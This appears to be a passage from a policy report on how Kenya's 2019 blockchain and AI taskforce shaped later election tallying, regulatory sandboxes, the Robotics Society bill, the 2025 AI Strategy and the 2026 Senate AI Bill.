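The taskforce advised the electoral commission to start with county assembly races. The commission's chairman, Wafula Chebukati, had already spoken in August 2018 of using blockchain to give candidates live access to results.

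The taskforce cited Sierra Leone as proof that an election authority could run a blockchain tally. The tally was an outside demonstration by Agora, a Swiss company that recorded results from part of the country as an accredited observer. Sierra Leone's electoral commission publicly denied having used blockchain.

Kenya used paper ballots in its election on 9 August 2022. The electoral commission used electronic kits to identify voters by their fingerprints, and officials counted the ballots by hand at each polling station. For the presidential race, they then photographed the signed results form and sent the image to a public website, where journalists, parties and the public could download the forms and add up the votes themselves. The commission based its official declaration on the paper forms, which it checked against the images.

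Mucheru had hoped for a winner by midnight, but Chebukati did not declare William Ruto elected until 15 August, six days after the vote. The Supreme Court upheld the result in September, though four of the seven commissioners had disowned it.

The website offered some of the openness that the taskforce had wanted from a ledger. In one way it suited the problem better, because the photographed form let the public check whether an official had entered the right figure, whereas a blockchain can show that nobody has changed the figure since. The commission also reversed the taskforce's cautious order by treating the presidential race most openly and using a less visible process for the county assemblies.

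Nyabola did not list a pilot among the measures under way in 2021, and the 2022 election, which filled every county assembly seat, did not use a blockchain tally. It is unconfirmed whether the commission has since tested the technology on a smaller scale, for example in a by-election. The next general election is due in August 2027.

### Sandboxes

The taskforce wanted a regulatory sandbox, mainly for financial technology. Hernandez describes the plan as a special licensing process, with a joint policy from the ICT ministry and the Treasury. ITWeb Africa reported that Ndemo told a Nairobi conference in 2018 that the plan was to test innovations in a sandbox because there was not yet a full legal framework for using blockchain in transport, education or finance.

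The Capital Markets Authority issued its sandbox rules in March 2019, four months before the taskforce's report was published, so the published report cannot have prompted the scheme. The authority appears to have consulted on the idea as early as 2017, before the taskforce existed. The taskforce's draft of mid-2018 could in theory have affected the final rules, but the authority was already designing a sandbox and hardly needed the suggestion. The sandbox covers only capital markets products, so a firm with a new kind of loan or payment would have to go to another regulator.

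The Communications Authority, which regulates telephone, internet and broadcasting companies, followed in May 2021 with a framework for small community-run networks. It included a plan for a sandbox where these networks could try out unused mobile frequencies. The taskforce could have influenced the plan, since its recommendations came first, but Hernandez gives a more direct source. Access to those frequencies through a sandbox was among the main requests from the people the authority consulted. The plan was also much narrower than what the taskforce had in mind.

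Hernandez gathered comments for the review between September 2021 and May 2022, and found that Kenya was still making fairly limited use of sandboxes for ICT and digital services. The authority's scheme has since widened, or there is now a second one. *Blockchain and AI Task Force*, an undated entry in the OECD's policy database, describes a sandbox in which the authority works with ICT innovators generally. That is closer to the taskforce's proposal, but the authority does not license banks or lenders, so it could not suspend the financial rules that the taskforce most wanted to relax.

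## AI bills, strategy and draft policy, 2023–2026

### The Robotics Society's petition

The taskforce had not asked for an AI statute, and the first detailed proposal for one to reach parliament came from outside the government. In September 2023 Fred Ondieki Sagwe circulated a Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill on behalf of the Robotics Society of Kenya, a non-profit association. *Proposed Legislation for the Establishment of the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Sagwe, 2023) described the proposed society as a professional body for people working in the field. Sagwe then petitioned parliament under Article 119 of the constitution, which gives everyone the right to do so. According to parliament's petitions tracker (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), the Speaker of the National Assembly presented the petition on 30 November 2023 and sent it to the Public Petitions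 Committee.

The petition only asked members to start the process by which a bill gets a sponsor in the house and a timetable of readings, but many people took its text for an ordinary bill. In July 2024, Kivuva told subscribers to the Kenya ICT Action Network's mailing list that parliament had no such bill before it (*Kill the Kenya Robotics And Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023*, 2024).

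The original text would have made it an offence to run a robotics or AI business without registering with the society, punishable by a fine of up to one million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) quotes the licensing clause, under which the society would grant licences on terms that a county official considered appropriate, an odd arrangement for a national body. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024) also mentions regular audits and reporting.

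The technology industry objected strongly to the bill in February 2024. Alex Gakuru, a law lecturer leading a delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce, called for its withdrawal at a session with the National Assembly's communications committee. Mwanaspoti's *Why IT experts want State to reject the new robotics bill* quotes his warning that it "will spell a national disaster". He thought it was poorly drafted, open to challenge in court, and mainly about robots despite its title. WeeTracker's *Kenya’s Attempt To Control AI Has Not Gone Down Well* adds the complaint that the drafters had not consulted people in the sector. AI Kenya, a group that promotes data science, called the bill a severe threat to innovation. Elizabeth Mutua, a university lecturer, wanted a proper AI law but saw this bill as a way to create offices and taxes.

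Kenyan technologists had fought a similar plan before. In June 2022 parliament passed a bill that would have required ICT professionals to hold a degree and a licence. Kenyatta declined to sign it after the industry complained. A licence for AI work threatened the same self-taught programmers and small firms.

Members of the Public Petitions Committee were also suspicious that an industry would ask to regulate itself when they met the society. Business Daily's *Why Kenya should delay AI laws* dates the meeting to June 2024. The Mount Kenya Times' *House Committee Considers Petition On The Proposed Enactment* quotes Marwa Kitayama, the member for Kuria East, asking, "Is there more to this bill than meets the eye". Sagwe replied that the society was simply borrowing from the GDPR. That explains little, because the GDPR regulates the use of personal data and does not require AI developers to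 get a licence from their own association.

The taskforce had recommended a permissive environment for AI and a regulatory sandbox. The society's compulsory licensing scheme was close to the opposite, because a start-up would have needed permission before it had anything to test.

The society later revised its bill. The new version, *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023), is still dated September 2023 but cites a draft law from 2025. It has no licence clause and offers every Kenyan free membership. It would ban social scoring and facial recognition in public places, set strict requirements for other high-risk AI and leave low-risk systems largely unregulated. Its aims also include a universal basic income, AI development in Swahili, data centres in every county and government-funded chess clubs. Gakuru's complaint about drafting still seems fair, because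 one clause would have the society regulate robotics and AI "by-products", a term that seems to be left over from a law on tea or coffee.

The revised text does not mention the taskforce, but it is closer to the taskforce's main idea than most official documents of these years. It promotes using blockchain to manage national and county treasuries in order to deter corruption, the same argument Ndemo had made about IFMIS. It also calls for a sandbox policy and would have the society advise the minister on new trends, much as the taskforce's "brains trust" was meant to do. The society may have taken these ideas from the 2019 report, but many blockchain enthusiasts shared them, and Sagwe credited Europe.

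The committee tabled its report on 3 December 2025, 21 months after its deadline of 29 February 2024, and sent it to the petitioners. As of June 2026, Parliament's tracker marked the petition "Concluded" and recorded no motion for the house to adopt the report. *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the society's bill as a draft that had made no progress.

According to CMS, the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for AI in 2024 but had not finalised it or published it as a legal notice when CMS wrote. The code is meant to protect citizens' rights while organisations develop AI systems. A code of practice would suit the taskforce's preference for light regulation better than a licence would.

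### The AI Strategy

The ICT ministry began work on the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) in April 2024, while the petition was pending, and launched it on 27 March 2025. The drafters reviewed earlier policies and research, interviewed specialists, held focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, led the interviews and meetings. Germany, the European Union, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry supported the work.

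In the acknowledgements, John Tanui, the ministry's principal secretary, thanked all of these as well as a National AI Working Group and a steering committee, but not Ndemo's taskforce. He also thanked the cabinet secretary for "her" support, although William Kabogo signed the foreword, so the passage probably dates from the short tenure of Kabogo's predecessor, Margaret Ndung'u. Mucheru, who had promised the taskforce full support, had left the ministry in 2022.

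The ministry built the strategy on three pillars:

- AI digital infrastructure, meaning affordable access to the computing and networks that AI needs;
- data, including a lasting supply of it for Kenyan developers;
- AI research and innovation, with the aim of making Kenya a leader in building models.

The strategy added four enablers that cut across the pillars: governance, talent development, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion. Under governance, the ministry planned to strengthen the legal framework to protect privacy and hold public bodies to account, while keeping it flexible. The first milestones included a national AI policy, research hubs, pilot projects and a system for monitoring progress.

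The drafters mention the taskforce twice. In their review of Kenyan law and regulation, they repeat its point that rules should balance innovation with the protection of citizens. In a list of Kenya's strengths, they cite the taskforce as proof of political will. Both passages count as acknowledgements under this report's test, and they are clearer than anything in CIPIT's summary of the Master Plan.

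They are much weaker as evidence of influence. The ministry could cite the taskforce as a sign of political will without having followed its advice or even read its report, because appointing it was enough to show that will. The passage on regulation does carry over an idea, but nearly every government that writes an AI strategy promises to balance innovation with protection, and the drafters would very likely have done so if Mucheru had never appointed the taskforce. CIPIT lists the 2019 report among the strategy's sources, which shows that the drafters knew of it. A stronger case would need a specific proposal that appears in both documents and is hard to find elsewhere.

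Both the taskforce and the ministry wanted training, better infrastructure, local research, and partnerships between the state and private firms. For infrastructure, the taskforce had mostly wanted more fibre-optic cable, while the ministry was also thinking about high-performance computing and data centres. The taskforce proposed local research as a response to the dangers of AI, whereas the ministry chiefly wanted Kenyans to build AI models and sell them.

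The taskforce and the ministry agree most closely on data. The taskforce had warned that a shortage of local data made bias likely in Kenya. The ministry addressed that problem more directly than the taskforce had, giving data its own pillar and calling for models that fit local needs. But it also had more recent reasons to do so, since by 2024 companies around the world were competing for data to train large models.

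Blockchain, which the taskforce had proposed as a way around corruption in nearly every part of government, lost its central place. The ministry mentions neither blockchain nor corruption in the executive summary, and the strategy's table of key terms has no entry for distributed ledgers. The table does define generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or code), large language models, and a technique for grounding a model's answers in retrieved documents. The taskforce could hardly have planned for these, since it reported more than three years before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known.

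The ministry also placed new emphasis on data sovereignty, broadly, Kenyan control of Kenyan data. The taskforce had worried about state surveillance. The ministry also worried about dependence on foreign companies for models and computing. It still listed unauthorised surveillance as a risk, alongside automated cyberattacks and disinformation.

Inclusion received far more attention than in 2019. According to the AI Strategy, only 40.8 per cent of Kenyans used the internet in March 2024, so a plan built on online services could leave out more than half the population. The ministry made fair access one of the strategy's enablers and promised to reach underserved communities. The taskforce had aimed benefits at particular groups, such as farmers who needed subsidies, but usually through the national identity system.

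Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some people in technology policy thought the strategy premature and too close to the European Union's approach of sorting AI systems by risk. Cost is a more practical problem. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* reports that the government would need at least 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) by 2030, half of it for infrastructure. This figure is an estimate rather than a budget, and the ministry was counting on private as well as public investment.

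### From strategy to draft policy

The AI Strategy has no legal force. When it was launched, Kabogo promised to send parliament an AI bill within four months. Nation reports that the National Assembly also adopted a motion by Marianne Kitany on the need to regulate AI, and that Aurelia Rono, the principal secretary for parliamentary affairs, said the government would give the strategy a legal basis.

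The ministry began with the national policy, bringing together officials, academics, start-ups and civil society groups in November 2025 to draft it, and later asked the public for submissions. The next request came in a motion in Karungo Thang'wa's name on the Senate's order paper for 26 March 2026, which called on the ministry to develop a policy promoting AI and emerging technologies. This seems to be the policy the ministry was already writing. Thang'wa was apparently absent, and the deputy speaker deferred the motion, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Senate Debates* (2026).

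The motion's text is in the *Senate Hansard* (2026) on Mzalendo, a site that monitors parliament. It describes blockchain, AI and financial technology as forces changing the world economy, but the earlier Kenyan document it welcomes is the AI Strategy.

In July 2026 the ministry opened its draft AI and Other Emerging Technologies Policy for comment. Judging by its title, the policy's scope is almost as broad as the taskforce's was in 2018. The draft requires compliance with the Data Protection Act, a requirement with no counterpart in the taskforce's proposals. It is unconfirmed whether the draft names the taskforce.

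Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, described an official approach that included, besides the policy, a dedicated AI bill and tighter cybercrime law. The taskforce had also been firm about cybercrime, but it advised enforcing the 2018 Act, not extending it to AI.

### The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator (one who holds a party seat rather than a county seat), had by then put her own bill before the Senate. Parliament of Kenya's copy, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (Senate Bills No.4)* (2026), is dated 19 February 2026. The bill had its first reading on 2 April and went to the Senate's ICT committee. The public had until 5 May to comment, a period Ngugi (2026) considered short in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*.

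The bill would have sorted AI systems by risk and placed duties on the organisations responsible for high-risk ones. An independent AI Commissioner, appointed by the President with parliament's approval, would register and audit systems, investigate complaints and check products already in use. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026) lists the qualifications for the post as a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management.

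An AI Authority and an Advisory Committee would have joined the commissioner. The Authority would have set industry standards and run sandboxes for start-ups. The committee would have tracked new risks, ethical questions and the effects of AI on jobs. EY notes that the committee's members would have come from government, the data commissioner's office, scientific bodies, business and civil society.

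The penalties included fines of up to five million shillings or a percentage of annual turnover. Some offences, including harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), carried up to two years in prison. Nyamu defended the bill on the radio station Spice FM in March. In The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, she argues that it would close gaps in older laws, whose drafters had not foreseen the technology's effects, without limiting the use of AI.

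The bill's sandboxes overlap with the taskforce's advice, and its Advisory Committee is the closest match in these official proposals to the taskforce's brains trust. The committee would have had a wider membership than the brains trust but would have covered only AI, whereas the taskforce wanted experts to watch emerging technology in general. The rest of the bill would impose much heavier regulation than anything the taskforce recommended. It is inconsistent with a permissive environment because it would have a commissioner register AI systems, backed by criminal penalties.

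The bill's stated models were the AI Strategy and the EU's AI Act, according to The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. This links the bill to the taskforce only weakly and indirectly, because the bill's drafters cited the strategy and the strategy's drafters cited the taskforce. The strategy clearly took the general point about balance from the taskforce, but the European law is a far better explanation for the bill's risk categories and the duties attached to them. It is unconfirmed whether the bill itself names the taskforce.

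The Senate's ICT committee opposed the bill in October. Members thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. Many Kenyan AI firms are start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending or education, and they have little money for lawyers. The committee also thought that legislation should wait until Kenya has a national AI policy, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

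There is a good case for settling the policy before passing a law. The ministry had put a national policy among the strategy's first milestones, and a law passed first might create a commissioner and an authority that the policy then gave different work. But Ngugi points out that the rejection leaves Kenya without a dedicated AI law, and the Data Protection Act covers only part of the field. Its rule on automated decisions, for example, does little about deepfakes.

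The committee's worry about stifling a young industry is also close to the taskforce's 2019 view, but need not have come from it. AI Kenya and the American Chamber of Commerce's delegation had made much the same argument to parliament about the robotics bill in 2024, and Business Daily's article on delaying AI laws had urged Kenya to create good conditions for innovation first and regulate later.

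The committee can only advise, and the full Senate decides. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) lists the bill at the second-reading stage without a recorded vote. On 4 December 2026, Whitehead still described the committee's position as a recommendation, so the Senate had probably not yet voted.
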